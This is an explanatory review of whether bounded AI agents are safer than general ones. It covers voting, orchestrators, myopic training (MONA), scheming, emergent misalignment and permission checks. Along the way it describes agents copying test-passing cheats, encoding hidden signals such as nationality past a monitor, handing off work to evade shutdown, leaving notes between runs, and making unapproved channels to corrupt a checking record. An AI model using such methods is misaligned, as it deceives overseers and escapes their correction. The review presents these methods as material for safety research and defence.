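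An agent that only compares two dates would have no reason to mention the deadline. A firm could add a second bounded agent that looks for approaching deadlines in every case, which would probably catch Anna's. But somebody has to think of each check beforehand, and experienced advisers are valuable partly because they notice things that aren't on any list. The same applies to research, where an unexpected result may mean the original question was the wrong one, and to managing a project whose aims change.

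However, the agent in Anna's case was free to raise the deadline and still didn't. The models in Epoch's tests and on the Remote Labor Index could also plan their own work, and they failed at most of it. A company that chooses bounded agents today gives up less than it may seem, because much of the work that bounded agents miss is work that general agents can't yet do reliably either. It will give up more if general agents keep improving as fast as they did on the freelance projects, where the best result rose more than sixfold in nine months.

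## Whether dividing a long task among bounded agents recreates a general one

If bounded agents could share a long project, a company might get the work done without using a general agent. The group would have to be reliable enough to finish and safer than the general agent it replaces. Good individual agents don't guarantee either, because small errors add up over many steps and agents that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

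### How checking each step changes the odds

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of finishing it correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Now suppose that three agents do each step separately and the system takes the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability

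3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

Each step is now 99.97% reliable, and the whole job succeeds 97% of the time. The price is three times as much computing.

Voting works best on small tasks. Three agents can easily agree on the next entry in a form, but if each did the whole 100-step job alone, they would probably produce three different results, with no majority. Dividing the work therefore helps make checking by vote possible.

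The 97% figure depends on the agents making their mistakes independently, and copies of the same model often don't. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if all the copies share some of their mistakes.

| Share of mistakes that all copies make together | Success over 100 steps with three votes | Success with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten | 88% | 90% |
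| Half | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

Adding voters can't remove a mistake that they all make. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that if voters' answers have an average correlation of ρ, then *N* of them are worth about

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.25, nine voters are worth three, and a million are worth slightly less than four.

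Shared mistakes can also make a wrong answer look certain. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates how often a majority of nine agents is wrong on a yes-or-no question when each agent is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.96% of the time. But if one case in ten misleads the whole group, for example through a false document they have all read, and each agent is wrong 80% of the time in those cases, the majority's overall error rate rises to 11.57%. If each agent is wrong 90% of the time in the misleading cases, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. A person who can check only a few verdicts might then do better to start with the unanimous ones than with the close ones.

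Real models do share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions. (Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain some of the shortfall.)

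Using models from different companies, as Hyland and colleagues recommend, may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more mistakes, which supports the advice, but it also found that more accurate models share more mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' work were about as correlated across providers as within one. It is probably safer to use a different kind of check where one exists, such as running a program or looking up a billing code in the official list.

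### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

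The system, called MAKER, works like this:

1. An agent receives the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It chooses one move.
2. It also writes down the new position, which is all that the next agent needs.
3. MAKER throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers often come from confused reasoning.
4. It keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

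If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is only one tempting wrong answer, then an answer that gets *k* votes ahead is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For an agent that is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million steps. Agents would solve the 20-disk puzzle only about a third of the time at that rate. A lead of four votes raises this to about 99%. Much longer tasks therefore need only slightly more voting per step, as long as each agent makes just one move. If each agent made many moves before the vote, the amount of voting needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves, because identical sequences would become rare.

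MAKER solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that made roughly one mistake in a thousand moves when its answers were short. The mistakes were mostly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never failed the same step both times. But some steps in the full run were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

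This is good evidence that a long job doesn't need a long-running agent. No agent in MAKER had a goal beyond the next move, and the whole system could only solve the puzzle. But people had already done the part that takes general ability by writing the strategy into every agent's instructions. Each move also had one right answer, and a computer could compare answers exactly. The clinic could use something similar to copy thousands of diagnosis codes into forms, but not to decide how to argue a difficult appeal.

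Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which MAKER does, from insight, which it doesn't attempt. They have begun to extend MAKER by letting some agents propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but people already know how to divide that problem.

### When several agents do better than one

MAKER could use extra computing power for votes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether teams also do better than a single agent when both use the same amount of computing power. They tried 260 combinations of nine models, six tests and five arrangements: a single agent, a group working separately, a group that debated, a group under an orchestrator, and a group under an orchestrator whose members could also talk to each other.

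| Test | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator. The average change over all the tests and teams was −0.3%.

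The financial work divided naturally. One agent could read the news, another the company's filings, and a third could study the effect on its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the blocks. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used computing power that the team needed for planning.

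Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass this threshold on more tasks, and companies that still divide those tasks would need a reason other than performance, such as safety or privacy. The threshold may change, since the newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of the tests used only 20 tasks each.

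Errors in groups working separately were "amplified" 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how much more often the groups failed. Measured by failed tasks, the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Both measures suggest that it helps to check the work before combining it.

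The study tested the effect of dividing a task among agents, not of bounding each agent. All the agents had the same tools, and the members of a team differed mostly in their assigned roles. The study therefore can't show how much performance a team would lose if each member also had narrower knowledge or fewer permissions.

### Work that is hard to divide

Agents can share some tasks in which each step depends on the one before, despite what the Minecraft result might suggest. MAKER made a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, where every move depends on the last. The difference seems to be how much an agent has to know to continue. The position of 20 disks fits in a short message, but a research project has no such summary, because the next step may depend on everything the researchers have tried, why it failed, and what they were hoping to find.

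Suppose a team is looking for the cause of a disease, and its fortieth experiment gives a strange result. This might be an error, or it might mean the team has been asking the wrong question. An agent given only the instructions for experiment 41 can't tell which. Strategy has the same problem. Whether a company should open a second factory depends on its debts, its rivals and its other plans, so an agent given information about only one of these may give advice that is bad for the company as a whole, even if it makes sense for that part.

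Voting is also less useful here, because there may be no single right answer and the best idea may come from a minority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that there is nothing to check a long-term plan against and that early errors affect every later step.

Hyland and colleagues don't think bounded agents should do all of this work, and they warn that specialists may cope badly when conditions change. They would train specialists to recognise the limits of their competence and pass difficult cases to a person or a more general agent. How bounded the system remains depends on how often specialists pass cases on. If the clinic's specialists pass on one appeal in 50, a general agent has a small and easily supervised role, but if they pass on half, the clinic is mostly using a general agent.

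The Navier–Stokes agents did original research as a team, but they ran on a general model, so we can infer little from their success about what specialists could do.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A team of agents can cause harm even when the work divides well and every member follows its own rules. In an earlier example, two harmless answers together revealed a patient's diagnosis. The problem is easier to analyse in an example about money.

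Suppose the clinic has ten payment agents, and each may spend up to $1,000 a day without approval. The clinic also wants to be sure that no more than $5,000 leaves its account each day without approval. If *xᵢ* is what agent *i* spends, then each agent's contract *Pᵢ* and the overall requirement *G* are

*Pᵢ*: *xᵢ* ≤ 1,000

*G*: *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *x₁₀* ≤ 5,000.

All ten agents can comply with their contracts while $10,000 leaves the account, so testing them one at a time would never reveal the problem.

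The clinic could lower each limit to $500. The ten contracts would then guarantee *G*, which is a very simple example of the theorems that Hyland and colleagues say the field needs. But an agent with an $800 bill would have to wait for approval even on a day when the other nine spent nothing. Alternatively, one program could track total spending and block any payment that would push it over the overall limit. This would leave less of the budget unused, but every payment would depend on that program.

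Few safety requirements are this simple, because most harms can't be added up like dollars. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a group often lacks the safety properties of its members. For example, research shows that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. This might happen if each agent always stops when a person tells it to, but first hands its unfinished work to another agent. If the clinic stops them one at a time, each agent obeys and the work continues.

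### How harmful abilities recombine

A team lacks an ability only if all of its members lack it, so agents that are each too limited to cause serious harm may be able to cause it together. Each time one agent calls on another for help, the team recombines some of the abilities that were separated, even if the agents aren't colluding.

Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into tasks, and then gave the tasks to separate Claude agents. Each task looked innocent on its own, so Anthropic's monitoring missed the pattern at first. People directed this misuse and the agents didn't escape control, but the case shows that a monitor has to track how the tasks fit together. The safest design may therefore need at least one component with a view of the whole system. That component can be less dangerous than a general agent if it can only raise an alarm or stop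 the work.

Agents can also pass hidden information through the interfaces between them. Hyland and colleagues warn that a planner could hide instructions in a search request, or that an agent could encode forbidden information in a message it is allowed to send. Strict formats limit how much an agent can hide. If a field accepts only one of 10,000 billing codes, a single entry can hide no more information than a four-digit number, far less than a doctor's letter could.

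### How an orchestrator becomes the general agent again

Something has to divide the work among the specialists. To do this well, the orchestrator may need to understand the whole task, see all the results and be able to call on any specialist. It then has, in effect, all of their permissions. If *A₁* to *Aₙ* are the sets of actions open to the specialists, an orchestrator that they always obey can use

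*A₁* ∪ *A₂* ∪ … ∪ *Aₙ*.

Suppose the clinic gives an orchestrator the goal of increasing the clinic's income and leaves it running for months. The orchestrator can't submit a claim or send a letter itself, but it can direct specialist agents to do so. It is in effect the billing agent from the first section, acting through other agents. The specialists might refuse an obviously wrong request, but each sees only a small part of the plan.

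Hyland and colleagues accept that such an orchestrator would bring back the general agent "at a higher level". They suggest giving orchestrators narrow jobs, such as deciding which specialist gets a case. Several independent orchestrators could check one another, the rules for assigning tasks could be open to inspection, and the most dangerous decisions could be left to people.

Some evidence suggests that orchestrators can be weaker than their workers. In a web research test, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three model families. This is encouraging because ability is safer in agents with small jobs than in the agent that directs them. But orchestrated teams of mixed ability generally did worse than teams in which every agent was strong. In a separate, preliminary comparison, the gap averaged 12.6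 percentage points.

An orchestrator may also need less information than it seems. In Krishnamaneni's model, nine agents vote in three groups, and each group reports only its number of yes votes. The orchestrator receives three messages instead of nine and always reaches the same verdict as it would from the individual votes. If each group reports only which side won, the error rate rises from 1.96% to 3.02%. Designers can therefore remove some information without raising the error rate, but they have to work out which.

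For predictable work, an ordinary program can be the orchestrator. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already fix the order of tasks in advance. A program that follows a fixed order has no goals and can't invent a new use for the specialists.

Open-ended work is different because the orchestrator has to decide what to do next in light of everything the team has learned, which makes its job hard to define narrowly. The tasks that are hardest to divide are therefore also the most likely to need a powerful orchestrator. Dividing a task recreates a general agent only to the extent that the division itself requires general judgement. Dividing up work on insurance forms requires very little, but dividing up a research programme may require nearly all the judgement a general agent would need.

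### How cheating spreads through a team

Independent checks can protect a team only if the agents don't learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents had to write programs that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and always failed correct code. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the problem. It could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer that test expected.

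When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This can cause voting to increase cheating rather than reduce it. If three agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat about 1.4% of the time. If all three have seen a successful cheat and each has a 94% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat 99% of the time. MAKER avoids the problem because its voters never see one another's answers.

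Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. An honest teammate's warning worked much better if it came before the system labelled the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that was not yet labelled, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

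Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid placed one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it grew only to 12%.

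Two results favour bounded agents. An agent that had seen a successful cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore remove most of the effect of seeing a cheat. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's successful cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

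Researchers planted most of the first cheats in these experiments, but cheating has also started spontaneously in a less artificial setting. According to tbreak, a technology news site, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. After one agent found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs, fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents examined the fakes, warned others and complained without human prompting, but Vaid notes that they had no way to stop the spread.

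### Whether this is collusion against people

Bengio and colleagues warned that capable agents might work together at people's expense because each would gain from it. Vaid's study doesn't test this, because its agents could copy a shortcut without making a plan, keeping a secret or trusting one another. Agents cheated about as often with a message from the cheater recommending the cheat (53 of 84) as without one (54 of 84). Many said they copied the cheat because the system had accepted it, which sounds more like a misunderstanding of the rules than a conspiracy. All the tasks were also programming problems with a faulty test, so they don't show whether agents would help each other avoid being shut down.

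The study does show that agents can fail together without colluding. A safety argument that multiplies the failure rates of several checks is wrong if one bad example can affect all of them.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes real incidents from 2026 in which groups of agents coordinated during an OpenAI task, although they had no approved way to communicate. They made their own channel, used it to organise, and tried to corrupt a record that others relied on to check them. Hyland and colleagues propose restricting agents to readable channels and monitoring those channels for collusion, but a monitor that watches only the approved channels would miss any that agents create themselves.

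These incidents were closer to collusion than anything in Vaid's experiments, but they were not a fair test of a bounded system. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests, and the agents were mostly trying to get the answers to their assigned task, not to gain power. Anderson also reports that OpenAI thinks one cause was training agents to work under an orchestrator, which made them more willing to defer to other agents. If that is right, developers who train bounded agents to cooperate will also have to teach them when to refuse another agent's request.

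## Whether a short horizon prevents long-term goals

In Vaid's experiments, starting a fresh agent for each task removed most of the effect of seeing a teammate cheat. But a fresh start doesn't change what the model learned in training, because every new agent runs on the same model. An agent that works for one minute and then shuts down might still favour a particular outcome that is a year away. How likely this is depends mainly on how developers trained the model.

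### Which kinds of training produce agents

In the online discussion of Bengio and colleagues' paper, the commenter who described agency as a spectrum said that four features of training make a dangerous agent more likely: rewarding outcomes, measuring those outcomes over a long time, giving the system rapid feedback from the world, and having the system's actions affect the outcome through much of the world.

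The table applies this to a clinic. An episode is one attempt at a task during training.

| Kind of training | What earns a reward | How far ahead rewards reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Matching existing data | No further than the answer | Predicting the next word in old letters to insurers |
| Reinforcement learning, short episodes | The result of a small task | Minutes or hours | Getting an insurer's website to accept a form |
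| Reinforcement learning, long episodes | The result of a long project | Months or years | Raising the clinic's income over a year |

Developers train most language models first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. In early 2025, the commenter placed the reinforcement learning stage many steps below the top of the scale, because its episodes were fairly short and only loosely connected to the outside world. Training on longer projects moves a model towards the top.

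A low position is less reassuring if the training data come from an agent. Suppose a company trains one model to raise clinics' income over a year, then trains a second model to predict what the first would do. The second learns only by prediction, but it may learn to plan like the first. The commenter accepted this exception but thought it unusual. It may be more common among bounded agents, since one cheap way to make a specialist is to train it on a general model's work.

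### Training without feedback on consequences

LawZero wants to train the predictor in its Scientist AI at the bottom of this spectrum. This requires what Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance, which means that no update to the model may depend on whether the effects of its answers were good or bad by any standard.

Training a model on the consequences of its outputs can cause problems even if it only makes forecasts. Suppose a model predicts whether an insurer will approve each request, and the clinic's staff drop any request that the model expects to fail. If developers score the model on what happens next, a forecast of refusal can never turn out wrong, because the insurer can't approve a request it never receives. Training would favour such forecasts, and patients would miss treatments that the insurer would have paid for. A consequence-invariant model is trained on a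 fixed set of past decisions, which its forecasts can't change, so training doesn't reward it for discouraging requests.

The model can still learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it how likely an event would be if it gave each of several different answers, so that training doesn't reward it for choosing a self-fulfilling one. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

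*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to choosing between versions of a model. Developers must not keep a version because its answers had the best effects after release, since that would also reward results. They may record those effects as data for a later model.

The 2026 paper also gives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

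P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group that fits the data about equally well, before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The paper doesn't measure either number, but argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the harm. The bound doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

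An agent trained on results lacks this protection, however short its episodes are. Suppose a developer trains the clinic's one-form agent in one-minute episodes and rewards it whenever an insurer accepts the form. If insurers are more likely to accept forms that exaggerate a patient's symptoms, training will make the agent exaggerate more often. There is then no reason to expect *C* to be small, because training reinforces whatever persuades insurers, including harmful methods.

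The effective horizon can also be longer than the training episodes. If each episode lasts at most a minute, but the company tries ten versions of the agent and keeps the one whose clinics earn the most over a year, it is selecting for effects up to a year away.

### Rewarding each step for its expected worth

MONA, Google DeepMind's version of myopic training, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer, which may be a person or another model, forecasts how much that step will help with the task. Farquhar and colleagues then train the agent to maximise only

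*r* + *a*,

where *r* is the immediate reward for the step and *a* is the overseer's approval. Nothing that happens in later steps affects the reward for this one.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired plan whose steps work only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent such a plan even if no person understands it. With MONA, the first step earns approval only if the overseer can see why it would help.

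The simplest of three tests, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. If the honest route took 10 steps and the dishonest one 25 (invented figures), the scores would be

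1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

Ordinary training therefore favours blocking the camera. MONA's overseer bases its forecasts on the intended way of doing the task, so it has no reason to approve of moving a block in front of the camera.

| Test | Dishonest plan | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write very easy tests, then code that passes only those | High measured score, poor code | Lower measured score, better code |
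| Loan applications | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary, then use it to decide | Used nationality secretly | Didn't use nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Block the camera and score twice | Blocked the camera | Scored once |

The programming and loan tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old language model, and each had only two steps. In the loan test, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues had arranged the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

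With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and doubtfully when the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality.

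### What MONA gives up, and where it fails

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

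MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. An agent can still flatter the overseer, or write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, much like the cheat that spread through Vaid's teams. Because the agent can gain by influencing the overseer, its training isn't consequence-invariant, and falls somewhere between prediction and ordinary reinforcement learning.

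Much depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues varied the loan test by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and basing their approval on the result, the hidden signals came back. A better forecaster can cause the same problem. A forecaster who notices the signal will correctly predict a high score, and an overseer who relies on that forecast will unknowingly reward the cheating.

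Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested an overseer that had to learn what to approve. In the data that Google DeepMind had released, agents blocked the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, they never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, but the overseer in that test already knew the right way to do the task. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might improve its performance or lead it to cheat.

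The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents and identifies rewarding only the final outcome as a serious weakness in long tasks. But the published tests of MONA are too small to show how much ability a leading model would lose if it were trained this way.

### Goals that reach past the training episode

Myopic training removes one reason for a model to develop long-term goals, but the model might develop them anyway. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how this could happen. He defines an episode by how far ahead training pressures the model to consider consequences. By that definition, the agent that a company selected for a year's income had a year-long episode, even though each session lasted a minute.

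Carlsmith is concerned mainly because goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose a developer gives a model five minutes to solve each maths problem. The model might learn the goal "solve this problem within five minutes", or it might learn "get this problem solved". Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as working on the problem now is the best way to solve it, so training does little to favour the first.

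A model may also measure time differently from people. It might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks because that was the limit in training. If a user then waits a week between replies, 100 clicks could take months.

On the other hand, training never directly rewards a goal that extends past the episode, and it penalises the goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's reward within the episode. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges future generations to solve the problem, it gets no reward. Developers can create such temptations deliberately. For example, they could offer a model one gold coin now or ten after the episode ends, and train it to take the one.

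Carlsmith expects this to work best before a model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might take the single coin to protect its real goal from being changed, then pursue that goal after its release. Carlsmith calls this kind of behavior scheming.

Longer episodes probably make long-term goals somewhat more likely, because they give the model more practice at thinking about distant consequences. Carlsmith admits that part of this view is a hazy intuition. But even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to have preferences about the next century.

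Carlsmith discusses training in which episodes are short but the reward depends on an evaluator's opinion of the long-term results, such as whether a decision will make a company successful in three years. MONA's approval can work this way. If the training succeeds, the model may adopt the long-term goal as its own. The evaluator also can't see three years ahead, so a model that would harm outsiders for profit might earn the same approval as one that wouldn't.

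The model might instead learn only to take steps the overseer would approve of, with no preference about what follows. Farquhar and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they measured what the agents did during the task, not what they would want afterwards. Researchers could test this by giving an agent trained with MONA a chance to affect something after its task has ended and seeing whether it does so.

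### When narrow training has broad effects

Carlsmith's argument is theoretical, but experiments have shown that models can learn much more from a narrow task than their developers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

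OpenAI soon found the same effect in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. In every field, the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

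Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A grader's score contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues think general malice must be easy for a model to learn, perhaps because the model already represents malicious characters from earlier training. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

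The training examples were single replies, so the training horizon was about as short as possible. The subject was sometimes as narrow as car repair, but the model's behaviour changed on questions about health, crime and power.

These experiments mostly used deliberately bad data, which a company building a useful agent would avoid. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, although the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Training on about 200 good examples was also enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

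Later work makes prevention look harder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned smaller models on several kinds of narrow data. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow task, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They also tried varying how the learning rate changed during training, but found no version that learned the task without the wider misalignment.

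The effect varied by question, with harmlessness scores that could range from 73 to 99 out of 100. A developer who tests a fine-tuned agent on only a few questions could easily miss the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that correct answers were harmless. The results may not conflict, because the two groups used different models and Wang's group defined misalignment more strictly. A company that fine-tunes an agent on good examples of its own work should still test the agent's behaviour on other subjects.

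The experiments show that a developer can't assume a model's preferences will be as narrow as its training task, and there is no obvious reason to assume that training on short tasks will produce only short-term preferences. The experiments don't show that the models had long-term goals, since a model can recommend robbing a bank without planning anything.

### Limits set in training

There is good evidence that a short training horizon can stop ordinary multi-step cheating in small tests. Whether it prevents hidden goals in a very capable model is still a matter of argument. The case that it does is most convincing when developers also avoid rewarding results, as LawZero plans to do, but that approach produces a predictor rather than an agent.

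An agent's training before the myopic training also matters. Farquhar and colleagues started one Camera Dropbox experiment with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. MONA could correct the habit because it affected the agent's behaviour during training. A language model that had picked up a long-term goal from earlier work on long projects might behave well in a series of five-minute exercises. Nothing in its behaviour would then need correcting, so the goal could remain after training.

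Few companies can set this limit themselves, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used commercial models with no extra training. A clinic could ask for a model trained only in short episodes, but it could not easily check that it had received one.

### Limits set only when the agent is used

A model with a long-term goal starts every run with that goal. A short run mainly takes away the opportunity to pursue it, and does so only if the runs are really separate.

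They aren't separate if one run can leave information for the next. Suppose each run reads a note *m* and some new information *x*, and then writes an updated note:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*m*ₜ, *x*ₜ).

If each run can leave a note for the next, a thousand one-minute runs can carry out a single plan that takes nearly 17 hours. The note could be outside any official memory, such as in an unsent email, a comment in a program or a line in a patient's record.

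People can also join short runs together without meaning to create an agent. One commenter on Bengio and colleagues' paper thought this could easily happen once a system's answers regularly affect the world. The commenter who had defended the spectrum agreed that a program that repeatedly consults a model and feeds back the results could be as dangerous as training over long episodes, but was much less worried about asking a model for a single plan. The predictor in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out plans that depend on memory.

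Some harm doesn't require memory between runs. A model that tends to exaggerate how ill patients are will do so in every run, because it is the same model filling in the same kind of form. Suppose this adds an average of $40 to each claim and the clinic submits 20,000 claims a year. The agent would overcharge insurers by $800,000 a year, even though no run had information about any other. A person checking the forms one at a time might never notice, but comparing several hundred forms with the patients' records would probably reveal it.

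Short runs can still make a long plan much harder to carry out, but only if the clinic controls everything that one run can leave for the next. That includes anything left in places where nobody expected an agent to store a plan.

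## Whether limits on permissions hold, and what they cost

The clinic can control what one run leaves for the next only by limiting what the agent can write, send and change. If ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, the agent can only propose an action, such as sending a specific form to a specific insurer. The software checks the proposal against lists of allowed actions, data and recipients, which nothing the model writes can change, and then either carries out the action or blocks it.

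### One request, step by step

Sohail and Haider built a system of this kind into a business application for managing clients, tasks and invoices, and described it in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (April 2026). Every action open to the agent has a typed action contract, which specifies what information the action needs and in what form, who may use the action, how to check it, and which part of the application carries it out.

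Suppose an employee asks the agent to update John's phone number, and the company has three clients called John:

1. The application works out which actions this employee may use, and shows the model only those.
2. The model chooses the action for updating a client and fills in the name "John" and the new number.
3. Software checks the employee's permission again, then checks that the required details are present and valid.
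4. A search finds three matching clients. The software changes nothing and returns the three names.
5. The employee picks the right John.
6. The application makes the change through the same code as its ordinary screens, which also confirms that the client belongs to the employee's part of the company.

When Sohail and Haider turned off the checks, the model picked one of the Johns itself, got it wrong and reported success.

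The agent attempted the same 25 requests with and without the checks. It completed 23 with them and 17 without. It made no unsafe changes with the checks and two without, both to the wrong client's records. The application's older security rules stopped three unauthorised requests even with the new checks off, but they couldn't stop these two changes because the employee was allowed to change any client's record.

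The agent with more restrictions finished more work partly because the checks produced useful error messages. When an employee asked the agent to add a new client called Acme, the software returned an error listing the missing email address and phone number, so the model prompted the employee for them. Without the checks, the error showed only that the request had failed, and the model retried with guessed details until the third attempt went through.

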